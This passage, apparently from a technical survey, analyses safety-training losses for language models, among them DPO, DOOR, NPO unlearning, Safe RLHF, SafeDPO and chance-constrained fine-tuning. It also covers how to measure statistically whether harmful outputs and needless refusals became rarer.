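Both additions raise the loss for the bad ending, but neither loss rises in the last column. DPOP penalises a fall in the refusal's probability but doesn't rule it out. With λ at 5, the loss still falls if the refusal's probability halves and the listed harmful answer becomes more than 64 times rarer.

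The supervised term does limit the total probability of harmful answers. If the total loss on a prompt is L, the target refusal has a probability of at least e^(−L/λ), so all harmful answers together have a probability of at most 1 − e^(−L/λ). In the good ending, this limit is 0.43, well above the true value of 0.03. The limit is much weaker when a model can refuse in many ways. If the target refusal is one of a thousand equally likely refusals, the limit can't go below 0.999, even for a model that always refuses.

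#### Balancing the two gradients

Too much support for the refusal can raise the harmful answer as well. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out how much is too much. Let w⁺ and w⁻ be the weights that a loss puts on the two gradients, and let ρ be the cosine similarity of the gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their norms. If ρ is positive, a small step lowers the rejected response without lowering the chosen one when

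ρ × ‖g⁻‖ / ‖g⁺‖ < w⁺ / w⁻ < (1/ρ) × ‖g⁻‖ / ‖g⁺‖

DPO's weights are always equal, so their ratio is one, whether or not one lies in this range. Take the earlier example in which DPO made both responses less likely, with squared norms of 1 and 4 and an inner product of 1.5. The range runs from 1.5 to 2.67:

| w⁺ | w⁻ | Ratio | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (DPO) | −0.50 | −2.50 |
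| 1.41 | 0.71 | 2 | +0.35 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 (strong supervised term) | +1.50 | +0.50 |

Chen and colleagues' method, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients during training so that the ratio of their weights stays near ‖g⁻‖ / ‖g⁺‖, the middle of the range on a log scale. It works with any loss of this kind and needs little extra computation, since the output layer's gradients estimate the norms well enough. In their runs on Pythia-2.8B, DPO often lowered the likelihood of both responses, and contrastive preference optimization, which includes a supervised term, sometimes raised both. With calibration, the likelihood of the chosen response more often held steady while that of the rejected one fell.

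The effect on general ability depended on how well training had gone without it. These are averages over six benchmarks:

| Model and loss | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO | 45.52 | 45.78 |

The 12-point gain is measured against an uncalibrated run that had failed. That run scored 22.7% on ARC, a set of science questions with mostly four options, which is no better than guessing. Calibration fixed the failure but made little difference to runs that were already working. These benchmarks also don't measure harmful outputs. The second row of the weights table suggests a possible drawback for safety, since the likelihood of the rejected response falls much more slowly there than under DPO.

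### DOOR: supervised refusals plus NPO

Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR) drops the comparison altogether. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, add supervised training on the refusal to NPO on the harmful answer:

−log π( y⁺ | x, first k tokens of y⁻ ) − (2/β) log σ(−u⁻)

Because k varies at random, the model is trained to refuse after a harmful answer has begun, which ordinary refusal pairs don't train it to do. This training acts directly on the second factor in the earlier product for harmful mass, the chance that a compliant opening leads to harmful output. The rest of the loss is a retain term on ordinary instructions.

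#### How its gradient differs from DPO's

Leave out the harmful beginnings and scale both losses so that their weights start at one:

| Loss | Weight on the refusal | Weight against the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2σ(−βΔ) | 2σ(−βΔ) |
| DOOR | 1 | 2σ(u⁻) |

Suppose β is 1, the harmful answer has become a hundred times less likely, and the refusal's probability has not changed. DPO's weight on the refusal has dropped to 2% of its initial value, because it shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely relative to that one harmful answer. DOOR's weight on the refusal is still one. Its training signal weakens when the refusal is likely in absolute terms, because the refusal's own gradient shrinks as its probability approaches one.

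Zhao and colleagues also expect DOOR to generalise better, because its gradient contains a term that slightly lowers the logits of all responses. In DPO, the corresponding terms for the two answers cancel. With the weights above, they also cancel in DOOR at the start of training, and the term appears only as the harmful answer becomes rarer. It then shifts probability to the refusal from every other answer, harmful or not. This may help to reduce harmful answers that are not in the training data, but it could equally cause needless refusals, so the argument needs testing.

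#### Results on Llama and Gemma

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-It on 400 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and 400 ordinary instructions. For a fair comparison, they also used the beginnings of harmful answers in supervised training and DPO. A variant, W-DOOR, puts extra weight on the refusal tokens, such as "cannot", that a DPO-trained model favours most strongly compared with the reference model.

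The first four columns of figures show attack success rates. "Begun" means the answer already had a harmful beginning, GCG and AutoDAN are automated attacks, and "Turns" means a conversation of several turns. XSTest gives the share of safe questions the model refused, and HellaSwag measures common sense. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Begun | GCG | AutoDAN | Turns | XSTest | HellaSwag |
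|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 | 40.9 | 57.7 |
| Llama | Supervised | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 | 39.6 | 56.4 |
| Llama | DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 | 45.6 | 56.4 |
| Llama | DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 | 40.7 | 56.5 |
| Llama | W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 | 44.0 | 57.3 |
| Gemma | None | 34.6 | 19.0 | 9.8 | 55.4 | 42.2 | 53.6 |
| Gemma | Supervised | 1.0 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 51.3 |
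| Gemma | DPO | 6.0 | 14.8 | 4.8 | 44.6 | 43.8 | 47.8 |
| Gemma | DOOR | 0.9 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 52.5 | 40.7 | 50.4 |
| Gemma | W-DOOR | 0.5 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 34.7 | 44.0 | 50.7 |

DOOR beat DPO on every single-turn attack and refused fewer safe questions. But supervised training alone produced nearly all of the improvement on attacks that give the model's answer a harmful beginning. Adding NPO lowered the success rate of these attacks by only 1.6 percentage points for Llama and 0.1 for Gemma. NPO helped more against GCG, where it removed about a third of the remaining successes. NPO without the supervised part performed more like DPO than like supervised training, and plain gradient ascent substantially reduced the models' general ability.

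Multi-turn conversations remained a problem. In these conversations, DOOR barely changed Llama's rate and did worse than DPO on Gemma. The GCG and AutoDAN figures probably make all the trained models look safer than they are, because Zhao and colleagues tuned those attacks against the original models, not the trained ones.

The probabilities support their account of DPO's weakness. After a harmful beginning, the DPO model gave the refusals in the training data an even lower probability than the original model did. DPO and NPO also changed the models' predictions mainly in the first few tokens, while supervised training with harmful beginnings changed them at later positions as well.

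### Do rewordings become rarer too?

Unlearning research has tested this most directly, because a deleted fact is easy to recognise when reworded. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied NPO to Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU. One question was which language an invented author writes in. The probability score for the original answer, that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience, fell from 0.98 to 0.06. That counts as forgetting by the usual measures, but the model still replied that she mainly writes in English.

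To see whether this was typical, Li and colleagues collected alternative answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. A judge model rated the most probable ones closest in meaning to the target answers, the ones they wanted to delete. As NPO training made the target answers less probable, it made these alternatives more probable, and they kept much of that increase. The final model's answers were also much closer in meaning to the target answers than those of a model retrained without the data. Gradient ascent also moved probability to the same alternatives at first, but then it ruined the model.

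The news benchmark shows the same gap between wording and content. The scores measure how well a model reproduces articles word for word and how well it answers questions about them:

| Model | Word-for-word recall | Knowledge of deleted articles | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| NPO with retain term | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |

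NPO removed the wording more thoroughly than retraining did, but most of the knowledge survived, and the model lost some knowledge it should have kept.

When training suppresses a response, other responses must gain probability because the total is always one, but this doesn't determine which ones gain. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in concluding that some of the probability necessarily moves to responses with the same meaning. *ReLearn* (2025) found different outcomes in two models at the level of single tokens. In Llama 2, which had several plausible candidates, NPO promoted the second most likely token, which could also be sensitive. In Gemma, which had one dominant candidate, the probability spread over random tokens.

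Wang and colleagues took the answers that an NPO-trained model gave at the end of training and found that updates throughout the run had been making those answers more likely. The penalty therefore steers a model consistently towards particular replacement answers, even though nobody chose them.

#### Penalising the model's own alternatives

To fix this, Li and colleagues also penalise the likely replacements. One version spreads the penalty at each position over the listed token and the model's other top candidates. A stronger version samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the data to be forgotten. With either version, the listed answers and their probable alternatives both became less likely.

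They also tested the methods on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, where random guessing scores 25%:

| Zephyr-7B | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 45% | 58% |
| NPO | 27% | 30% | 44% |
| With sampled answers | 26% | 27% | 54% |

The main gain was in general knowledge, since NPO had already brought scores on hazardous knowledge close to chance. Multiple-choice accuracy also doesn't measure what a model would write if asked for help.

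Using this remedy for refusal training would require a judge to pick out the harmful samples first, as in reinforcement learning with a safety grader. Otherwise, it would penalise refusals, because a refusal is a safety-trained model's most likely answer to a dangerous request. Even with a judge, the rarest harmful answers would again be missing from the samples.

#### When the penalty did carry over to unseen requests

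Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, found much better generalisation. They divided 200 harmful requests from HarmBench into 100 for training and 100 for testing, with no overlap. Their method, Safe Unlearning, combines an NPO-style penalty on harmful answers with supervised refusals and a retain term. The table shows attack success rates on the unseen requests, asked plainly or with hand-written jailbreaks, and the share of 250 safe XSTest questions that the models refused:

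| Model | Training | Plain | Jailbreaks | Safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Retain term only | 25% | 67.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised refusals | 17% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO, large β | 0% | 24.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO, small β | 0% | 0.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Retain term only | 67% | 74.2% | 2.8% |
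| Mistral-7B | Supervised refusals | 34% | 27.3% | 5.6% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO, large β | 0% | 7.7% | 17.6% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO, small β | 0% | 0.4% | 24.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Safe Unlearning | 1% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

Penalising 100 listed answers was associated with a large drop in harmful answers to other requests. Training on supervised refusals alone did much worse than in the DOOR experiments, probably because the refusals here never followed a harmful beginning. The results don't favour NPO over DPO, though. DPO with a small β suppressed jailbreaks slightly better than NPO but produced more needless refusals, and all the DPO runs included the retain term.

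Zhang and colleagues attribute the generalisation to features that harmful answers share. Answers to different harmful requests form a cluster in the model's internal representations, and many begin with the same phrases. For one unseen harmful request, Safe Unlearning cut the probability of a common opening word from 0.23 to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, while the same word still had a probability of 0.93 for a question about business etiquette. Attack success on Llama also fell from 87% to 0% when the answer already had a harmful beginning, so the effect extended beyond openings.

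NPO on TOFU gives the model nothing to replace the penalised answers, so the model would naturally turn to another phrasing of the same fact, whereas Safe Unlearning supplies a refusal that suits every harmful request. This probably explains much of the difference in their results, but no experiment here varies only that factor.

Generalisation can also go too far and weaken knowledge that should be kept. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with over 350,000 questions at varying distances from the deleted biology topics. Removing knowledge of virology, for example, may also weaken a model's knowledge of allergies. The pattern of damage was nearly the same in three other models, so it seems to depend mainly on the unlearning method. Safe Unlearning did less damage in a much smaller test by its own developers, in which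 Llama still gave useful answers to 97% of 100 harmless questions close to the penalised topics, and Mistral to 99%.

The harmful answers that models still gave after Safe Unlearning were often open-ended, such as posts arguing that some group is a burden on society. Practical instructions for a given crime tend to share the same few steps, so penalising one version also makes many others less likely. An argument of that kind can draw on many different claims, so penalising one version has much less effect on the others.

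## Can a limit on harmful outputs be built into the objective?

In theory, a developer can build in a rule that every disallowed answer must have zero probability, and the formula for the best model under that rule is simple. But the rule covers every possible response, so nobody can train on it directly. Practical methods limit something easier to compute, such as the average score from a model of harm or the margins of listed pairs, and so lose part of the guarantee.

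### Safe RLHF and its cost model

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collect separate judgements of harm and helpfulness. Crowdworkers label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together train a cost model C, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. For a pair in which answer a is more harmful than answer b, the cost model's loss is

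−log σ( C(a) − C(b) ) − log σ( s_a × C(a) ) − log σ( s_b × C(b) )

where s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe.

The first term is the usual comparison, and the other two fix the zero point. If both answers are harmful, costs of 3 and 1 give a loss of 0.49, while costs of −1 and −3 give 4.49, although the gap between the costs is 2 in both cases. A cost of zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe on every prompt. A reward model fitted only to comparisons can't provide this boundary. The boundary is only as accurate as the cost model, and across three rounds of training, the cost models classified between 84.5% and 95.6% of test answers correctly.

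Dai and colleagues wanted every answer the model could give to have a cost of at most zero. Since reinforcement learning can't easily ensure that, they limited the average instead:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ −d

where d is a setting that makes the limit stricter. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the limit. It acts as an adjustable weight on harm, because the model trains to maximise

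average reward − λ × ( average cost + d )

and λ itself changes as training goes on. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also handle images, gives the update explicitly:

log λ(new) = log λ + α × λ × ( average cost + d )

With λ = 1, a learning rate α of 0.1 and d = 0, an average cost of 2 raises λ to 1.22, and the next updates put more weight on avoiding harm. If the average cost is −2, λ falls to 0.82.

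Dai and colleagues applied this to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to a set of evaluation prompts harmful, and 2.45% after three rounds of training. The multiplier wasn't the only cause of the drop, because from the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that worked to the training set. In one comparison that isolated the multiplier's effect, Dai and colleagues replaced it with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

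The drop in harmful answers is large, but Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out. The paper adds a safety test based on an upper confidence bound on cost.

### Why a limit on average cost isn't a limit on harmful mass

Suppose that 95% of a model's answers have a cost of −1 and 5% are seriously harmful, with a cost of +10. The average cost is −0.95 + 0.50 = −0.45, so the model still meets a limit of zero. The update rule above would then lower λ, and training would put less weight on harm.

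More generally, if safe answers have an average cost of −s and harmful ones an average cost of h, the model meets a limit of zero whenever its harmful share is at most s / (s + h):

| Average cost of safe answers | Average cost of harmful answers | Largest harmful share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +10 | 9.1% |
| −1 | +1 | 50% |
| −10 | +1 | 90.9% |

A model can therefore meet the limit without giving fewer harmful answers, if its safe answers get even safer scores from the cost model. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "safety compensation".

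A similar pattern appears in real scores. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a Safe RLHF model and its own SafeDPO model with a public cost model that closely resembles the one used in Safe RLHF training. The Safe RLHF model had a lower, and therefore better, average cost (−11.8 against −7.7), but 8.75% of its answers had a cost above zero, compared with 4% for the SafeDPO model.

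A stricter limit on the average cost guarantees little unless it is close to the lowest possible cost. If the lowest possible cost is −10, an average of −5 guarantees only that at most half the answers are harmful. Guaranteeing at most 5% would require an average of −9.5. If costs have no lower bound, no value of d limits the share of harmful answers.

Setting the cost of every safe answer to zero works better, because safe answers can then no longer offset harmful ones. The model in the example would have an average cost of 0.5. Limiting the average to 0.05 would ensure that at most 5% of answers cost 1 or more, and at most 0.5% cost 10 or more. It would still allow many answers that cost only slightly more than zero.

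If every answer the grader labels harmful has a cost of 1 and every other answer has a cost of 0, the average cost equals the rate of harmful outputs as measured by the grader. Safe RLHF could then limit that rate directly. But this cost doesn't distinguish mild violations from severe ones, so it provides a less informative training signal. Dai and colleagues found that even the graded scores of an ordinary safety classifier reduced harm much less than their cost model did. The rate is also an average over prompts, so a 1% limit would allow a model to answer harmfully every time on one prompt in a hundred.

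### SafeDPO

Kim and colleagues return to the original rule, in which every answer must have a cost of at most zero. They give each unsafe answer a reward of minus infinity and leave the other rewards alone. The exact RLHF solution then becomes

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x) for safe answers, and 0 for unsafe ones

In the four-class example, if the two harmless classes have equal rewards, the probability of the listed refusal rises from 0.30 to 0.375 and that of the other harmless answers rises from 0.50 to 0.625. The total probability of harmful answers, both listed and unlisted, falls from 0.20 to zero.

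This ideal policy requires correct safety labels for all possible answers and a reference model that gives safe answers at least some minimum probability on every prompt. Kim and colleagues also assume that rewards are bounded, and prove that a large enough finite penalty then brings harmful mass as close to zero as one likes. For example, if rewards differ by at most 1, β is 0.1, and safe answers have at least a 10% probability under the reference model, a penalty of 1.91 is enough to reduce harmful mass to 0.1% on every prompt. This does limit harmful mass, but the result describes the optimum of an objective that covers every response.

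#### What survives in the training loss

SafeDPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, with a safety label for each answer. It treats them as follows:

- If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

The loss on a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer is

−log σ( βΔ − M )

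where Δ is the reference-relative margin and M is an extra safety margin. Pairs of two safe answers get the ordinary DPO loss.

Kim and colleagues prove that relabelling the pairs in this way gives the same expected loss as the ideal preferences would, and that M doesn't change the optimum. But both results concern expectations over the preference distribution, and a low loss on a finite dataset doesn't imply that the model is near the ideal policy. DPO's guarantee that a listed unsafe answer becomes very rare still holds, provided that its label is correct and training drives the loss on its pair towards zero, but the guarantee for unlisted harmful answers is lost.

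In the four-class example, with β at 1 and M at 2, the SafeDPO loss falls from 2.127 to 0.314 in both the good and bad endings, but harmful mass is 0.03 in the good ending and 0.501 in the bad one. Like Constrained Preference Optimization, SafeDPO rewards a wider margin but does not constrain the rest of the distribution.

Dropping pairs of unsafe answers avoids rewarding the milder one, but it removes training data from the prompts where a model does worst. If a model gives harmful answers to a prompt 90% of the time, 81% of the pairs sampled from it contain two unsafe answers. Training doesn't directly lower the probability of a harmful answer that appears only in such pairs. Pairs of two refusals stay in the data, and in the SORRY-Bench experiment those pairs made models refuse less.

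*BSO* (2026) describes the safety margin as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective, but in practice it keeps the updates strong for longer. With the settings Kim and colleagues used, M = 10 and β = 0.1, the weight on a mixed pair falls to half its maximum only when Δ reaches 100. Raising the margin to M = 50 made the model less helpful.

#### What the experiments measured

Kim and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The first two columns below give the percentage of answers to test prompts that a cost model scored as safe, with and without the extra margin. The last two columns give XSTest results judged by GPT-5.1, with M = 10 for SafeDPO and no margin for the DPO models.

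| Training | Safe, M = 0 | Safe, M = 10 | Safe answers to harmful XSTest prompts | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 38.6 | 51.6 | 14.5 | 0 |
| Same, only pairs with a safe winner | 50.5 | 62.1 | 26.5 | 0.4 |
| DPO on harmlessness | 76.8 | 93.9 | 81.5 | 4.0 |
| Safe RLHF | – | – | 84.5 | 3.2 |
| SafeDPO | – | 97.2 | 100 | 12.4 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the margin alone isn't enough, which is clearly right for models trained on helpfulness. But for DPO trained on harmlessness, adding the margin cut the gap to SafeDPO from about 20 percentage points to about 3. SafeDPO was more helpful than that model, scoring 4.86 against 3.43 on a scale where the helpfulness-trained DPO model scores 10. SafeDPO's perfect score on XSTest is harder to interpret, because the DPO models in that test had no margin and SafeDPO refused three times as many harmless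 prompts as the nearest of them.

The measured share of unsafe answers also depended on the judge. On the main test set, it was about 3% according to the cost model and zero according to GPT-4. When five people rated answers to 100 test questions, they rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 93.2% of Safe RLHF's and 43% of the starting model's. SafeDPO therefore made harmful answers much rarer but did not eliminate them, as its ideal policy would. In the eight-model comparison by Cherednichenko and Klypa, its attack success rate was no lower than plain DPO's.

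### A separate margin for each kind of harm

A low overall rate of harmful answers can hide a high rate in one category. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests in nine categories and 30% in a tenth, its average over the categories is 3.9%, which passes a limit of 5%. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a separate constraint for each category of harm.

The method gives each category its own safety margin, which grows while the model still produces unsafe answers in that category and shrinks once it improves. In SafeDPO's formula, this amounts to replacing M with M_k for category k. When βΔ is 3, a pair with no margin has a weight of 0.05, while a pair with a margin of 5 has a weight of 0.88. Training therefore continues on the weak category after it has nearly stopped on the others.

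Unlike a fixed margin, this margin changes with the model's behavior, so training uses information about absolute failure. But it can only change how strongly training acts on the available pairs. If a model's remaining harmful answers about weapons look nothing like the rejected ones in the data, a larger margin for weapons may only make those rejected answers even rarer. The method also needs correct category labels, and a limit for a whole category applies only to the average across its requests.

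In tests with two base models and six competing methods, Yang and colleagues report better overall helpfulness and harmlessness, less variation in safety between categories and a smaller gap between the best category and the worst. The method's aggregate scores include 77.5 for compliance on XSTest and 8.47 for helpfulness on a PKU-SafeRLHF test. Neither these scores nor the smaller gap shows how safe the worst category became, since the gap would also shrink if the best category got worse.

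### Limits on the probability of harm

Several methods from 2026 replace the average with something closer to a probability. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the trained model's whole distribution of costs with a reference model's. Its constraint, called first-order stochastic dominance, requires that for every cost level, the trained model exceed that level no more often than the reference model does. At a cost of zero, this means harmful answers can't become more common. The model with 5% of its answers at +10 would fail, whatever its average, if the reference model never gave answers that bad. But the limit is relative, so if the reference model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, the trained model can too. Training uses a softer version of the constraint, which penalises the parts of the distribution where the trained model is worse.

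Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst few per cent of answers, a measure from finance called conditional value at risk (CVaR). If the worst 5% have an average cost of at most zero, fewer than 5% of answers can be harmful, because otherwise all of the worst 5% would have positive costs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model that can adapt to different CVaR levels when in use. The paper leaves open how a developer should choose the level, and its evaluation relies mainly on reward or cost models.

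Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use an explicit probability limit, known as a chance constraint, to keep a model safe while it learns a new task from data that contains harmful examples. For a fixed set of prompts with safe answers, they measure how much log-probability each answer has lost since the start of fine-tuning. At most 5% of the answers may lose more than 0.1, or about 10% of their original probability.

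Training can't use a count like that directly, because it jumps whenever an answer crosses the threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smoother quantity that is never smaller than the true share. With their main settings, the replacement simplifies to

average of max( 0, loss in log-probability ) ≤ 0.005

This is again a limit on an average, but gains on some answers can't offset losses on others. If more than 5% of the answers lost over 0.1, the average would exceed 0.005, so meeting the limit guarantees the original constraint on those examples. At each step, the method follows the ordinary fine-tuning update unless that update would risk exceeding the limit, in which case it makes the smallest correction needed. The guarantee assumes exact gradients, but real training estimates them from small batches, so it can overshoot the limit.

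In the hardest test, half of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful answers and the other half of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of 700 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, according to a classifier, and the accuracy on the mathematics after fine-tuning:

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful, constrained | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, constrained |
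|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0 | 63.7 | 36.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6 | 68.1 | 54.8 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6 | 89.4 | 79.4 | 35.5 | 26.8 |

The constraint worked as designed, since the harmful rates stayed within about one percentage point of where they started, although two of the three models learned less mathematics. But a model that gives harmful answers to 79% of harmful prompts can still satisfy this constraint, because the 5% in the limit refers to safe answers in the dataset that became less likely and has no direct connection to the share of outputs that are harmful. Llama's harmful rate had been 55.3% before the preparatory training on safe answers, so the constraint preserved a model that was already less safe than the original.

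Entesari and Fazlyab suggest, as future work, applying the chance constraint to the model's own answers instead, with a reward model to score them. This would limit the harmful-output rate itself, as measured by that reward model on the training prompts.

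## What evidence would show that disallowed outputs became rarer?

A developer can get the most direct evidence by sampling answers from the model before and after training, with the same prompts and settings, and having a judge label each answer harmful or harmless. The share of harmful answers in each sample estimates the harmful-output rate, and the difference between the two shares estimates how much training changed it. When harmful answers are rare, measuring their rate takes many samples, and the judge's mistakes can easily outnumber the real cases.

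### Why training metrics can't replace the count

In the four-class example, the DPO loss and the margin were the same whether harmful mass fell or rose. Preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher, is even less informative because it keeps only the sign of each margin.

Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, shows that this accuracy estimates the probability that the model orders a random pair the way the judges did, for one particular distribution of pairs. About 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. In Li's tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the preferred response a higher probability per token in 77% of 5,120 pairs. More pairs would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't measure how often the model writes harmful answers,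 because a model could order every pair correctly and still almost never write any of the responses in them.

### How many answers a claim needs

Suppose a developer samples n answers, each to a new prompt drawn at random, and none is harmful. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

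p ≈ 3 / n

If 300 answers contain no disallowed outputs, the developer can claim a rate below 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 such answers.

A low upper bound doesn't show that training helped. If the models before and after training both give 30,000 clean answers, both rates are probably below 1 in 10,000, but either model could be the safer one. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂, a developer needs roughly this many answers from each model:

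n ≈ 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, so it would detect a real fall of this size four times in five. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, includes a calculator for this kind of problem.

| Rate before | Rate after | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
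| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

Many safety benchmarks have a few hundred prompts. With one answer to each of 300 prompts, a developer would expect three harmful answers at a rate of 1% and one or two at 0.5%, a difference too small to support a claim of improvement.

Such low rates still matter when people use a model heavily. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 tries is

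1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The 63% chance of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 tries assumes a new random prompt each time. If someone instead picks one prompt at random and repeats it 1,000 times, the chance depends on how harmful answers are distributed across prompts. It is still 63% if every prompt has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer, but only 0.1% if one prompt in a thousand always gets a harmful answer and the rest never do.

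### Many samples from few prompts

The figure of 30,000 answers assumes 30,000 independently drawn prompts. A developer might instead sample 100 answers to each of 300 prompts. If all are clean, the average harmful mass of those 300 prompts is still below 1 in 10,000. But the developer usually wants a bound for the wider population of prompts, and the guaranteed bound there is 3 divided by the number of prompts, or 1%. In the worst case, 1% of all prompts always get a harmful answer, and none of them happened to be among the 300 tested.

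Repeated samples weaken comparisons too. Suppose that one prompt in 50 gets a harmful answer half the time before training and a quarter of the time afterwards, while the other prompts never do. The overall rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, as in the second row of the table above. The number of answers needed now depends on the design:

| Design | Prompts per model | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model, one answer each | 4,700 | 4,700 |
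| Same prompts for both models, one answer each | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Different prompts for each model, ten answers each | 2,200 | 22,000 |
| Same prompts for both models, ten answers each | 660 | 6,600 |

Testing both models on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise because much of the luck in drawing easy or hard prompts cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons for this reason. Sampling ten answers per prompt requires fewer prompts but more answers in total for the same precision, since a second answer to one prompt is less informative than a first answer to a new one.

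Treating repeated samples as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by resampling whole questions when it calculates uncertainty. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A standard error half its true size makes a test appear to have four times as much data as it does.

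Another safeguard from the same paper is a null test, which compares two separate batches of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so if the analysis often finds a "significant" difference, its error bars are too narrow.

### What judge errors do to the numbers

A judge can miss harmful answers or flag harmless ones. Let s be its sensitivity, the share of harmful answers it catches, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless answers it flags. If the true rate is p, the judge flags a share of

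s × p + f × (1 − p)

If a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, then when the true rate of harmful answers falls from 1% to 0.5%, the share it flags falls only from 1.89% to 1.45%. Detecting that smaller change would take about 13,000 answers from each model, compared with 4,700 with an error-free judge.

This judge would also never pass all 30,000 answers as clean, because it would flag about 300 of them even if all were harmless. People would have to check every flag, which would remove the false alarms but not the misses. The upper bound on the rate of harmful answers would then be 3 / (s × n), where s is the share of harmful answers the judge catches and n is the number of answers. If the judge caught only half of the harmful answers, 30,000 apparently clean answers would give a bound of 2 in 10,000.

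Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both kinds of error by solving the equation for p:

p = ( flagged share − f ) / ( s − f )

For a flagged share of 1.89%, this gives the true 1%. But the developer has to estimate s and f from human-labelled answers, and those estimates are also uncertain. With 1,000 labelled harmless answers, the corrected rate would be about 1% plus or minus 0.7 percentage points, however many answers the judge had scored. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 47,000. When harm is rare, nearly all the uncertainty from labelling comes from the false-positive rate, so most of the labels should go to harmless answers. Lee and colleagues give a procedure for dividing the labels between harmful and harmless answers.

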